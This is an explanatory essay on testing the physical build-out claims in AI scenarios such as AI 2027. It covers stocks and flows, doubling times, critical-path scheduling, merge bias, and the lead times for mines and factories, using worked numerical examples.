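# Checking the Build-Out Chains in AI Scenarios: Critical Paths, Stocks and Flows, and Doubling Times

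## What a build-out chain is and which quantities describe it

A build-out chain is a set of production steps in which the output of each step is used to build or run the next. For example, a copper mine supplies a motor plant, the motor plant supplies a robot factory, and the robots work on new mines and factories. Many scenarios of the world after advanced AI depend on such a chain to turn an advance in software into many physical things within a few years.

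*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, contains a typical build-out chain. In its version of 2028, superintelligent AI systems plan new industrial zones in America and China. Existing factories switch to making robots, the robots help to build better factories, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month. *AI 2027* estimates that this robot economy would double in about a year if it had to rely only on its own output, and faster while it can trade with the ordinary economy.

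Other estimates are similar. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on robot factories that build robot factories, estimates that the first doublings would take roughly a year each. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US production statistics to reach about the same estimate for a fully automated economy, in which AI and robots can do all the work that people do in production.

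A yearly doubling can look reasonable for each part of a chain and still be wrong for the whole chain, because each part is usually estimated as if the others were already in place. In Forethought's reasoning, a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and, working day and night, might do $240,000 worth of labour a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only the rent on an existing factory. Once the robots have to build the factories too, Forethought's estimate rises to between one and two years (cheap AI labour then brings it back down to about a year or less). The gap is even wider in Binder's numbers. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock earns back its price in six weeks, but the whole automated economy, including its power plants, machine tools and buildings, needs about a year to double.

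### A small chain with numbers

The figures in the table below are invented round numbers, except the robot factory's nine months, which is the slow end of a range that *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) gives for China. Each robot has 40 motors and each motor contains half a kilogram of copper, so a robot needs 20 kilograms. The chain has no outside suppliers.

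| Step | Output now | Robots a year this allows | Lead time for new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper mine | 3,000 tonnes a year | 150,000 | 5 years |
| Motor plant | 4 million motors a year | 100,000 | 1 year |
| Robot factory | 100,000 robots a year | 100,000 | 9 months |

At the end of the chain, 200,000 robots are already at work, some of them digging copper and some putting up buildings.

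Those 200,000 robots are a stock, an amount that exists at a moment, while the factory's 100,000 robots a year are a flow, an amount per unit of time. The lead time in the last column is the time from the decision to build or order something until it delivers, including any wait in a queue. The mine's lead time therefore starts well before anyone digs, while the owners are still waiting for a permit or a place in an equipment maker's order book.

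Confusing stocks with flows is probably the easiest mistake to make with these quantities. Suppose the factory never expands and no robot wears out. After a year there are 300,000 robots at work, up 50%, and after another year 400,000, up 33%, but yearly production has not grown at all. Published figures also differ in whether they describe a stock or a flow. Forethought reports that the number of robots in the world, a stock, last doubled in six years. Denain and Rivière report doubling times for yearly production, a flow, ranging from six months for humanoids to about eight years for robotic arms. The two sources don't contradict each other, but their numbers aren't directly comparable.

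The difference between a stock and a flow also matters in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots went from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 in successive years. Lee accepts that manufacturing tends to scale predictably once it has started, but objects that a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week would not be economically viable. Cotra's series is a flow (robots made per year), but the amount of work done depends on a stock (robots in working order). A factory that makes 1,000 robots a week, each of which lasts a week, never has more than about 1,000 working.

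A flow also needs a clear unit. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* comes to 12 million a year. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, the world made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, and about 16,000 humanoids. Twelve million is about a third of the first number and 750 times the second. *AI 2027* refers to "a variety of robots", so how surprising its claim is depends on which machines it covers.

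### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate, g, is the continuous rate of increase per year. A quantity that grows at g is multiplied by e^g each year, where e is about 2.718, and by e^(gT) over T years. It has doubled when e^(gT) equals 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so

doubling time = 0.693 / g.

The quantity g is the natural logarithm of one plus the ordinary percentage growth rate, so for growth of 30% a year, g is ln(1.30), or about 0.262.

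| Growth per year | g | Doubling time | A quantity growing at about this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.034 | 20 years | Today's economy, in *AI 2027* |
| 9% | 0.086 | 8 years | Robotic arms made per year, in Denain and Rivière |
| 12% | 0.113 | 6 years | Robots in existence, in Forethought |
| 29% | 0.255 | 2.7 years | Drones made per year, in Denain and Rivière |
| 52% | 0.419 | 20 months | An automated economy that reinvests half its output, in Binder |
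| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | The robot economy of *AI 2027* |
| 300% | 1.386 | 6 months | Humanoids made per year, in Denain and Rivière |

The annual growth percentage and g are nearly equal when growth is a few percent a year, but at the speeds in these scenarios they differ too much to be used interchangeably. Growth of 100% a year is a g of 0.693, and a g of 1 is growth of 172% a year.

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand (1,024) and twenty by about a million, which allows a quick check of a claim. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 12 million is a factor of 750, or a little under ten doublings (ln 750 divided by 0.693 is 9.6). If all the robots in *AI 2027* were humanoids, production would have to double 9.6 times in the three and a half years from mid-2025 to the end of 2028, or once every 4.4 months. At the recent pace of one doubling every six months, production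 would reach 12 million a year in the spring of 2030. Denain and Rivière distrust even the six-month pace, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

A common mistake is to confuse output that doubles every year with growth that doubles every year. In their introduction to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from Kokotajlo's team, Rodriguez and Cox write of "economic growth roughly doubling every year", presumably meaning that the economy doubles. If the growth rate itself doubled every year, an economy growing at 5% would be growing at 160% five years later.

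The other confusion is between a doubling time and a payback time. Forethought observes that US manufacturing in 2022 produced value equal to a little under half of its physical capital, and reads this as a doubling in about two years. Two years is the payback time, which is how long the existing factories alone would take to produce new capital equal to their own value. If each new machine starts producing as soon as it is finished, the additions compound. Then g is 0.48, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.48, or 1.4 years. Construction time and wear make the doubling time longer.

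### Two ways a step can hold up the chain

A step can deliver late or deliver too little. In the small chain, both problems occur at the mine.

Suppose the plan is to double robot output every year, from 100,000 a year now to 200,000 after one year and 3.2 million after five. The motor plant and the robot factory have lead times of a year or less, so they could keep up for a while if orders are placed in time. But the mine's 3,000 tonnes of copper a year are enough for only 150,000 robots, and planned output passes that number after seven months. This is a limit on a rate, because the mine is already running but doesn't produce enough copper per year.

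To meet the plan's target of 64,000 tonnes a year after five years, the owners would have to order another 61,000 tonnes of mine capacity. A mine ordered today delivers its first copper in year five, so the order would end the shortage that year but do nothing for the years before. The wait between the order and the first copper is a delay, and making the new mine twice as large would not shorten it.

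So each problem needs its own test. For a delay, add up the lead times of the steps that have to wait for one another, and compare the total with the date in the scenario. The longest such sequence is the critical path. For a rate, divide the yearly supply of an input by the amount that each robot needs, and compare the result with the promised yearly output. A step can easily pass one test and fail the other. The old mine has no delay and too low a rate, and the new mine has the reverse. The remedies differ too: ordering earlier helps with a delay, and using less copper per robot helps with a rate. (In a chain that builds its own successors the two are not fully separate, because each generation of factories has to wait for the one before it, and a repeated delay slows the growth itself.)

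Denain and Rivière found both kinds of limit in real robot production. The delay comes from building factories, which takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The rate limit comes from the supply of reducers, the gear units between a motor and a joint that lower speed to increase force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid of the design they studied uses six, so current production is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all the reducers go to humanoids.

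A growth rate taken from history can be several times too high if it ignores these limits. Denain and Rivière imagine a huge jump in demand at the end of 2027 and ask how many humanoids a year the world could be making three years later. Extrapolating from past surges, such as wartime production of tanks and aircraft, gives 10 to 30 million. After allowing for factories and reducers, they call 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. These estimates don't refute *AI 2027*, since Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that build robots.

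### Where the tools come from

The methods for checking a chain are much older than the scenarios. The test for delays comes from project scheduling. In December 1956 the chemical company DuPont asked one of its engineers, Morgan Walker, to look into scheduling construction work, and he soon began working with James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand. Kelley and Walker (1959) described their method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, including the rule that a delay in a critical job delays the whole project by a comparable amount. They had first called the longest sequence of jobs the "main chain". Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that the name "critical path" came from the developers of PERT, a similar method. *Project network models past, present, and future* reports that a US Navy team devised PERT at almost the same time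 for the Polaris missile programme. The bookkeeping of stocks, flows and time lags owes most to Jay Forrester's book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), whose influence Lane (2022) reviews on its sixtieth anniversary in *Fons et origo*. Forrester wanted to help managers understand why their factories behaved as they did. Input-output analysis covers whole economies. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s from tables of what each industry buys from the others. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

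### The less studied half of the question

These tools are old, but people seldom apply them to AI scenarios. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes roughly this complaint, in an essay that gives Denain and Ho's own views rather than the research institute's. Their example is Cotra's prediction that technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft will exist a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs gets to work. For such a prediction to hold, AI has to become extremely capable, and extremely capable AI has to be enough to build the technology in the time allowed. Denain and Ho find the first part quite plausible and note that people have studied it at length, but they find very little work on the second. They propose that some researchers choose one technology, define it concretely, state their assumptions about the AI (how many copies, how fast, with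 what machinery), and then estimate the time or resources needed to build it.

They are also wary of the usual substitutes. A forecast of GDP may reveal little about when a particular technology arrives. The growth of fruit fly populations proves that physical things can double in days, but they regard it as weak evidence about what AI could build. The second point applies to *AI 2027*, which supports its doubling times by observing that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year and that plants and insects can double in weeks. Those comparisons make fast doubling conceivable, but they leave out copper mines and lead times.

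Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that it is often enough to model something weaker. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. This is a good argument, but it works in only one direction. As Denain and Ho acknowledge, if the weaker AIs could not build the technology, the smarter ones still might, and the exercise then yields only a more specific question about which ability would make the difference.

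Their essay is mainly about technologies that don't exist yet, where the hard part is invention. A build-out chain is often easier to study, because much of it consists of mines, motors and factory buildings that people already know how to make, and there are records of how long those took and how much they produced.

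## Turning a scenario into a table of steps, dates and quantities

Records of real mines and factories are useful only if there is something to compare them with, and most scenarios are stories, with the physical claims scattered among the politics. So the first job is to turn the story into a table:

1. Collect every dated claim about something physical, including the ones in footnotes and in passages about other subjects.
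2. Mark each claim as a stock or a flow, and write down its unit.
3. Compute the growth rate between successive claims about the same quantity. If it goes from Q1 to Q2 in T years, g = ln(Q2/Q1) / T.
4. For each item, add the inputs that it needs and the story omits.
5. Draw an arrow from each input to whatever needs it, with a date at both ends.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have already done something like the first three steps for its early chapters. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they listed the scenario's claims about 2025 in a spreadsheet and calculated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Those claims concern things like benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. The robots arrive in 2028, so nobody can grade the claims about them yet, but a checker can ask whether those claims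 fit one another and whether the inputs exist.

### The physical claims in AI 2027

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025 with two endings. The table below covers the "race" ending, in which AI development continues at full speed. It leaves out money, such as the trillions of dollars that Wall Street invests, because money is not a physical input.

| Date | Claim | Stock or flow | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
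| Mid-2028 | America and China open special economic zones, where they waive most regulations, and fill them with new factories | Neither (a start date) | None |
| End of 2028 | The zones make new robots | Flow | 1 million a month |
| End of 2028 | The zone economy doubles | Growth rate | About a year alone, less with trade |
| 2029 | America and China replace their AI chips | Flow | All of them |
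| Late 2029 | Robots and factories overcrowd the zones, so more zones open around the world | Stock | None |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy fills the old zones, the new zones and much of the sea | Stock | "large parts of the ocean" |
| 2030 | Factories and solar panels spread over prairies and icecaps | Flow | About three months |
| By 2035 | Planetary material is in orbit around the sun | Stock (a running total) | "trillions of tons" |
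| No date | Economic growth speeds up | Growth rate | About 1.5 orders of magnitude |

The chip row is easy to miss, because it comes from a passage about a treaty. It still needs factories.

The footnotes give reasons for some of these numbers. *AI 2027* uses the American conversion to war production in the 1940s as its model and assumes that superintelligent AI could direct such a conversion about five times faster. Co-author Scott Alexander explains the comparison in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, with the example of the Willow Run plant, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. A fifth of three years is about seven months, which fits the half-year between the opening of the zones and the million robots a month. However, Alexander describes the assumption as a conversion in one year, and is sceptical even of that.

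According to a footnote to the other ending, many of the "robots" there don't move around and would be better described as new machine tools or laboratory equipment. If the same is true of the race ending, the million robots a month are a mix of very different machines, and no single figure for copper or motors per robot will fit them all.

### The doubling times they imply

Two rows state a growth rate. To convert the 1.5 orders of magnitude to a doubling time, note that today's economy doubles in about 20 years, so growth 10^1.5 (31.6) times faster would double it in 7.6 months. That agrees well enough with "about a year alone, less with trade".

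The other rows need assumptions, and each assumption should go into the table next to the result.

| Claims | Assumptions | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Zones full in late 2029, old and new zones full in early 2030 | The new zones are as large as the old ones, and three months pass | 3 months |
| A million robots a month at the end of 2028, trillions of tons in space by 2035 | Each robot weighs two tons, "trillions" means two trillion, and the zones launch everything they make | 4.2 months |
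| The same two claims | As above, but the zones make launching machinery, and each ton of it has launched 1,000 tons of rock | About 1 year |

The last two rows compare a flow with a running total, so the formula in step 3 doesn't apply directly. If a flow starts at F a year and grows at a rate g, the total after T years is F(e^(gT) − 1)/g. Here F is 24 million tons a year and T is six years. Setting g to 2.0, a doubling every 4.2 months, gives just under two trillion tons. With the factor of 1,000, a g of 0.67 is enough.

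The launch claim may be compatible with yearly doubling, even though it sounds like the wildest in the story. That depends on how much rock a ton of machinery can launch, a figure the story doesn't include.

The claim about the ocean is harder to defend. Suppose robot production rises steadily from nothing in mid-2028 to a million a month at the end of the year, which makes 3 million robots, and production then doubles yearly. By February 2030 there are about 23 million robots, or 29 million with the 7.6-month doubling. A tenth of the ocean is 36 million square kilometres, so the zones would have to cover more than a square kilometre of sea for every robot by then. The zones at sea might hold something thinly spread and fast-growing, and *AI 2027* does mention, as an eventual possibility, an engineered alga that doubles twice a day. In that case, the early 2030 row describes a different technology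 from the 2028 rows, and the checker should give it its own chain.

### What has changed since April 2025

Kokotajlo's team have revised their dates for the AI several times, but not those for the factories. At publication, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, which they define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their medians ran from 2028 to 2035. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to December 2030 and Eli Lifland's to January 2035, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario.

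Later revisions moved in the opposite direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI good enough to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35-65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

For this reason it is better to record the physical dates as intervals from an anchor. In *AI 2027* the AI overtakes human experts around the end of 2027, and robot production reaches a million a month one year later. Moving the anchor to Kokotajlo's January median puts the million a month at the end of 2031. With the November forecast, the chain has roughly even odds of starting on its original date. Neither shift makes the one-year interval any more or less plausible, although a later start would leave more time for ordinary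 robot makers to expand first. (*AI 2040: Plan A* needs a different anchor, since it is a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.)

### Finding the missing steps

A reader can find what a scenario omits by asking what made each item in the table and what powers it, then asking the same questions about each answer.

For its car-factory comparison, *AI 2027* estimates the weight of Tesla's Shanghai factory from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same ratio it weighs about 590,000 tons. It makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year, or its own weight every five months. But most of the work of making the cars happens in other factories, which produce the steel, aluminium and chips, and the estimate leaves out their weight.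 If the suppliers, mines and power plants behind the cars weigh four times as much as the car factory (an invented figure), the whole system takes two years to produce its own weight in cars, instead of five months.

Robots also need electricity and datacentre chips to run. According to a footnote to the slowdown ending, they are smarter than people only while large AIs in datacentres control them, and without a connection they can do only simple jobs. If each robot draws half a kilowatt and uses another kilowatt of datacentre capacity, a year's production of 12 million robots needs 6 gigawatts for the machines and 12 gigawatts for the computing. Together that is nearly half of the 38 gigawatts that all the world's AI uses in the scenario's figures for 2026.

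The questions could go on forever, so it helps to have a list of endpoints. Ajeya Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI provides a good one. In her conversation with Timothy B. Lee, she defines it as AI with enough physical infrastructure to keep growing its own population without any human labour, mental or physical. If everyone died of a plague, the AI systems could repair their surroundings, run their power plants, dig up more quartz and turn it into more chips. Such an industry's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. The table below compares her list with the race ending.

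| Needed | What *AI 2027* includes | What a checker has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | Today's mines at first, later new ones, perhaps on the seabed | Tonnages, opening dates, refineries |
| Chip factories ("fabs") | Replacement of all AI chips in 2029 | Chips for the robots, new fabs and their equipment |
| Factories | Conversion of existing plants, then new ones | Machine tools, motors, other bought-in parts |
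| Power plants | Solar panels, possibly fusion | Power for the zones in 2028 and 2029, grid connections |
| Robots | A million a month | Wear, spare parts, repair |

*AI 2027* doesn't need all of this by 2028, because its zones employ people and trade with the rest of the world. It predicts in a footnote that the effect of trade will be huge early on and shrink once the robot economy needs more than the human economy can supply. The checklist helps identify which inputs come from outside the zones, and until when.

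### Lee's doubts

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when all the rows could be complete. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Part of the gap comes from different estimates of how long scaling up takes. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a robot prototype that can do what people do and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. At the rates in *AI 2027*, ignoring wear, the hundred-millionth robot is built in the autumn of 2031, little more than three years after the zones open. Lee reasons from cases like Starship, a company whose sidewalk delivery robots already worked well when he visited six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. He admits that he can't say exactly why. The case is a good reason to be wary of optimistic timelines,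 but it gives little basis for estimating how long scaling up would take, particularly in a world where superintelligent AI runs the factories and demand isn't a constraint.

Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and the textbooks, he thinks restarting the fabs might take decades, because so much of the knowledge is about which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on exactly those tasks because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. In a table, this dispute affects the lead time in the fab row. It matters less for *AI 2027* than for Cotra's plague scenario, because in *AI 2027* people are still working in 2028 and the AI can learn from them.

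Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs, while a person does the rest on site, for instance at one particular mine in Chile. This is his best point for someone filling in a table, because a row reading "mining: automated" would leave out that person. The number of people needed also grows with the chain. If people still do 1% of the work, then after 6.6 doublings that 1% requires as many people as all the work would have required at the start. At one doubling a year, that takes less than seven years. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole AI production chain and track that number. A column for "people still needed" would do this on a smaller scale.

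### How much detail

Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, asked how anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Nobody can do it cleanly, so a checker has to choose a point at which to stop tracing inputs.

A table that is too coarse hides the bottleneck. If it has a single row for "robot factories", making a million humanoids a month might seem to require only converting enough car plants. The limit that Denain and Rivière found in reducers shows up only if reducers have their own row. But a table with a row for every screw and sensor would be mostly blank, because manufacturers don't publish such figures, and filling the blanks with guesses would make the table look more precise than it is.

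A reasonable compromise is to start with Cotra's five items and split a row only when its parts have different lead times, come from different suppliers, or have other buyers competing for them. If nobody knows a figure even to within a factor of ten, the entry should be "unknown". How the rows are grouped can also change an average. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58-66% of the expected pace when they averaged over categories of prediction, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

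### Four errors and how to spot them

People usually confuse stocks and flows in a table like this by reading annual output as the installed base, for example by counting a full year's output of 12 million robots as already at work at the end of 2028. With the steady rise assumed above, only 3 million exist by then. A stock larger than everything produced so far is a sign of this error.

A reader can also mistake announced capacity for production. In a passage of the slowdown ending set in February 2028, converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, and output is expected to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. Entering the 100,000 as February's production gives a doubling time of six weeks, which is wrong because the factories have not yet been converted. Words like "might" and "projected" are signs that a figure is announced capacity, as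 is a plant that runs at full output from its first day.

Counting the same input twice is harder to spot, because each row looks fine by itself. In 2029 the fabs have to replace every AI chip in two countries and also supply the datacentres that control the new robots. A checker who compares each demand separately with the fabs' whole output will pass both. Adding up all the uses of each input and comparing the total with the supply catches the error.

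Finally, a step can depend on its own later output. New mines need robotic equipment from the new factories, and the factories need metal. Every growing industry contains a loop like this, but it becomes a mistake when the metal for the first factories comes from mines that those factories have yet to equip. *AI 2027* avoids this by starting with human mines. It also assumes that new mines will be ready by the time the robot economy outgrows the old ones, but gives no date for either event. A reader can test the loop by splitting each row into generations (old mines, first factories, new mines, second factories) and dating each input that passes from one generation to the next. If an input arrives after the step that uses it, the chain cannot start as described.

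## Finding the earliest possible date: the critical path

A planner who has a table of which steps depend on which others needs only a duration for each step to calculate the earliest possible date. This is the critical path method of Kelley and Walker, who told planners to settle the order of the jobs first and add times afterwards, because people who tried to do both at once got lost in hundreds of details.

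### A worked example

The chain below shows the steps for making a robot with metal from a new mine, using invented durations. At month 0 the owners start everything that can start: the mine, a components plant, the robot factory's building, and its tooling (the production-line machines, which suppliers make while the building goes up).

The forward pass goes through the steps in order and finds the earliest dates for each. A step can start once the last of its inputs is ready:

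earliest start = the latest of the earliest finishes of the steps it needs

earliest finish = earliest start + duration

The mine opens at month 30 and refining ends at month 33. The component plant has been ready since month 12, so it can start making components as soon as refining ends, and it finishes them at month 35. In the robot factory, commissioning (installing the machines, running them together and fixing what goes wrong) can't start until the tooling is ready at month 18, and it ends at month 22. Assembly needs both the components and a working factory, so it starts at month 35, and the first robot comes out at month 36.

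The backward pass starts from month 36 and works towards the beginning, to find how late each step can run without moving the finish:

latest finish = the earliest of the latest starts of the steps that need it

latest start = latest finish − duration

slack = latest start − earliest start

| Step | Needs | Months | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
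| Mine | – | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Refining | Mine | 3 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 0 |
| Component plant | – | 12 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| Components | Refining, component plant | 2 | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 |
| Factory building | – | 9 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| Tooling | – | 18 | 0 | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Commissioning | Building, tooling | 4 | 18 | 22 | 31 | 13 |
| Assembly | Components, commissioning | 1 | 35 | 36 | 35 | 0 |

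The critical path consists of the steps without slack, which are the mine, refining, components and assembly. Adding up every duration in the table gives 79 months, which is too long because many of the steps run side by side. Counting only the longest step, the mine, gives 30 months, which is too short because it leaves out the steps that have to follow.

Tooling and commissioning each have 13 months of slack, but they share the same 13 months. If the tooling arrives 13 months late, commissioning has no slack left.

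Now suppose better machinery halves the mine's time to 15 months. The components are then ready at month 20, but the factory is not ready until month 22, and the first robot comes out at month 23. Cutting 15 months from the mine brings the first robot forward by only 13 months, because the critical path now runs through the tooling, and speeding up the mine further would not bring the date any closer.

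People are not very good at guessing which steps are critical. In the first full test of the method, on a $10 million chemical plant, Kelley and Walker found that only seven of 156 deliveries were critical. The company's ordinary schedulers had left three of those seven off their own list of critical deliveries.

The calculation also assumes that there are enough workers and machines for all the steps that run at once. In one of Kelley and Walker's cases, the schedule needed 27 mechanics and the plant had eight, which made the critical path about 20% longer. The same kind of shortage can occur early in a scenario, when there are few robots. If a single robot crew had to build the mine, the component plant and the factory building one after another, the best order would deliver the first robot at month 54 instead of month 36.

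### What existing mines change

The world already has mines and stockpiles of metal, so the first robot doesn't have to wait for a new mine. With metal available from the start, the components are ready at month 14, the factory at month 22 and the first robot at month 23.

The 36 months is then the time until output can rise above what the old sources of metal allow. Suppose the new factory can make 25,000 robots a month, each with 20 kilograms of copper, so that it needs 500 tonnes of copper a month. If existing mines can spare 250 tonnes a month, the factory runs at half capacity from month 22 until components made from new metal arrive at month 35. A stockpile of 3,250 tonnes would cover the shortfall.

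So it matters whether a scenario describes a first unit or a large volume. The first robots can appear after two years and still be consistent with this chain, but if the factory has run at full rate since then, the scenario also needs a stockpile or more metal from existing mines.

### Paying for time

Spending more money can speed up most steps. Kelley and Walker gave each job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a "crash" duration, the shortest possible at any cost. Between the two, they usually assumed that each month saved on a job costs the same. The cheapest way to shorten a project is to repeatedly shorten whichever critical step costs least per month saved, checking each time whether the critical path has changed.

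In the example, suppose refining can be shortened by one month for $5 million and components by one month for $8 million. The mine can be shortened by up to 15 months at $20 million each, and tooling up by up to six months at $10 million each. Shortening refining and components brings the first robot from new metal to month 34 for $13 million. Reaching month 23 means shortening the mine by 11 months, for another $220 million. After that, both branches are critical, so each further month requires shortening both the mine and the tooling, at $30 million. Speeding up the tooling before that point would waste money, even though each month costs half as much as a month off the mine.

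This is why speeding up every job is rarely a good idea. About 10% of the jobs in Kelley and Walker's chemical plant project were critical. They calculated that the project could finish two months sooner at no extra cost, and four months sooner for 1% more in direct costs. They suspected that the first two months came from padding in the original estimates. Nobody ran the project by their schedule, but at DuPont's works in Louisville, where engineers did use the method, the average maintenance shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better analysis.

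Overlapping steps can also save time. An arrow in the table means that one step is complete before the next starts, but a mine may deliver its first ore while crews are still digging the rest. If the first ore comes at month 24, splitting the mine into two rows brings the first robot forward to month 30. Overlapping also risks rework, since owners who order tooling before the robot's design is final may have to order some of it twice.

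### Why the computed date tends to be too early

So far every duration has been a single number. Real durations are uncertain, and in a project with parallel branches this uncertainty makes the average finish date later than the calculated one, even if every estimate is unbiased.

If assembly needs two independent branches, each with a 50% chance of being ready by month 35, there is only a 25% chance that both will be ready by then. With five such branches the chance is about 3%, and with ten it is about one in a thousand. Schedulers call this merge bias. It arises because assembly can't start until the last branch is ready, so finishing one branch early doesn't make up for finishing another late.

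PERT, the US Navy's sister method, tried to deal with uncertainty but missed this effect. Its planners asked for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each job and turned them into an average, usually with the formula

expected duration = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6.

A mine with estimates of 24, 30 and 60 months gets an average of 34 months. This is better than using 30, because mines run late by more than they run early. But PERT then put these averages through the ordinary forward pass, and Kelley and Walker objected in 1959 that this shifts all the dates earlier. Suppose two independent branches each last either 30 or 40 months, with equal chances. Each averages 35 months, so PERT gives 35 months for both to finish. But the longer one lasts 40 months in three cases out of four, so its average is 37.5.

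The remedy is to keep the whole range of possible durations for each step. A computer can draw a random duration for every step from its range, run the forward pass, and repeat this a few thousand times. The results show how likely each finishing date is and how often each step is critical.

A branch with plenty of slack adds little merge bias. In the original example, the factory would have to be more than 13 months late to matter, but once the mine takes 15 months, the branches are only two months apart and either could hold up the step that needs both. A compressed schedule therefore has more merge bias than a relaxed one. Shared causes of delay also reduce the bias. If AI turned out to be a mediocre manager of construction sites, the mine and the factory would both be late. Two branches that always succeed or fail together have a 50% chance of both being on time, the same as each has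 alone. However, shared causes reduce only the merge bias, and they also mean that a bad surprise delays the whole chain at once.

### How long mines take

People often quote 16 years or so for a new mine, but this is seldom the right number for a scenario. It runs from the discovery of the deposit, and most of it has little to do with digging. Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, a study by the data company S&P Global with support from the US mining industry's association, split the average for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023:

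| Stage | All mines | Copper mines |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration, studies | 11.9 years | 12.4 years |
| Decision to build | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Construction to startup | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Total | 15.7 years | 16.2 years |

Permitting has no row of its own, although it can take up much of the time before construction. According to Manalo (2023), an S&P analyst who studied the same mines, permitting can take seven to ten years in the United States and around two in Australia and Canada. Even after a quick permit, a mine can take years to open. The Eagle mine in Michigan got its permit in 2007, just over a year after its feasibility studies, but didn't open until 2014.

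Other sources divide the stages of mine development differently. The International Energy Agency's *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021) gives four to five years for the construction phase of major mines, probably because its figure includes some of the planning that S&P counts separately.

The mine in the worked example takes 30 months, about the average for building a copper mine. The example therefore assumes that someone has already explored the deposit and obtained the permits. With S&P's copper averages, the same chain gives very different dates from other starting points:

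| Situation at month 0 | Mine opens | First robot from new metal |
|---|---|---|
| Permits granted, construction starts | Month 30 | Month 36 |
| Studies finished, no decision yet | Month 47 | Month 53 |
| Deposit not yet found | Month 196 | Month 202 |

A scenario that needs copper within a few years would start with deposits that geologists already know about. There are plenty, but many have been stuck for a long time. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) reports an average of 14 years for 203 mines now operating and nearly 30 for 29 that have had feasibility studies but have not opened. For mines due to start in 2026 or later, the main cause of delay is permitting. The Resolution copper project in Arizona, on land that Native American tribes consider sacred, received its final federal environmental approval in March 2026, about three decades after the discovery. It still needs state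 permits and may not open until the mid-2030s.

Manalo adds that nearly 30 years is five times the lead time of the 1990s. Part of that increase comes from the sample, which includes only deposits found in 1990 or later. Any mine in it that opened before 2000 therefore took no more than ten years. But the wait does seem to have grown. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) mentions a growing gap between the end of the studies and the start of construction.

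### How long factories take

Factories are much quicker to build. The six to nine months that Denain and Rivière give for China is a best case, and 10 to 12 months is more usual. Their main example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months.

How long a factory takes to build depends on which milestone counts as finished. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) counts ten months from groundbreaking to "production ready" for the Shanghai factory. By then Tesla had made whole cars there on a trial basis, but it still lacked the final manufacturing licence and had not begun to raise output. Tesla also knew how to build the line because it already made the same model in California, an advantage that the first large factory for a new kind of robot would not have.

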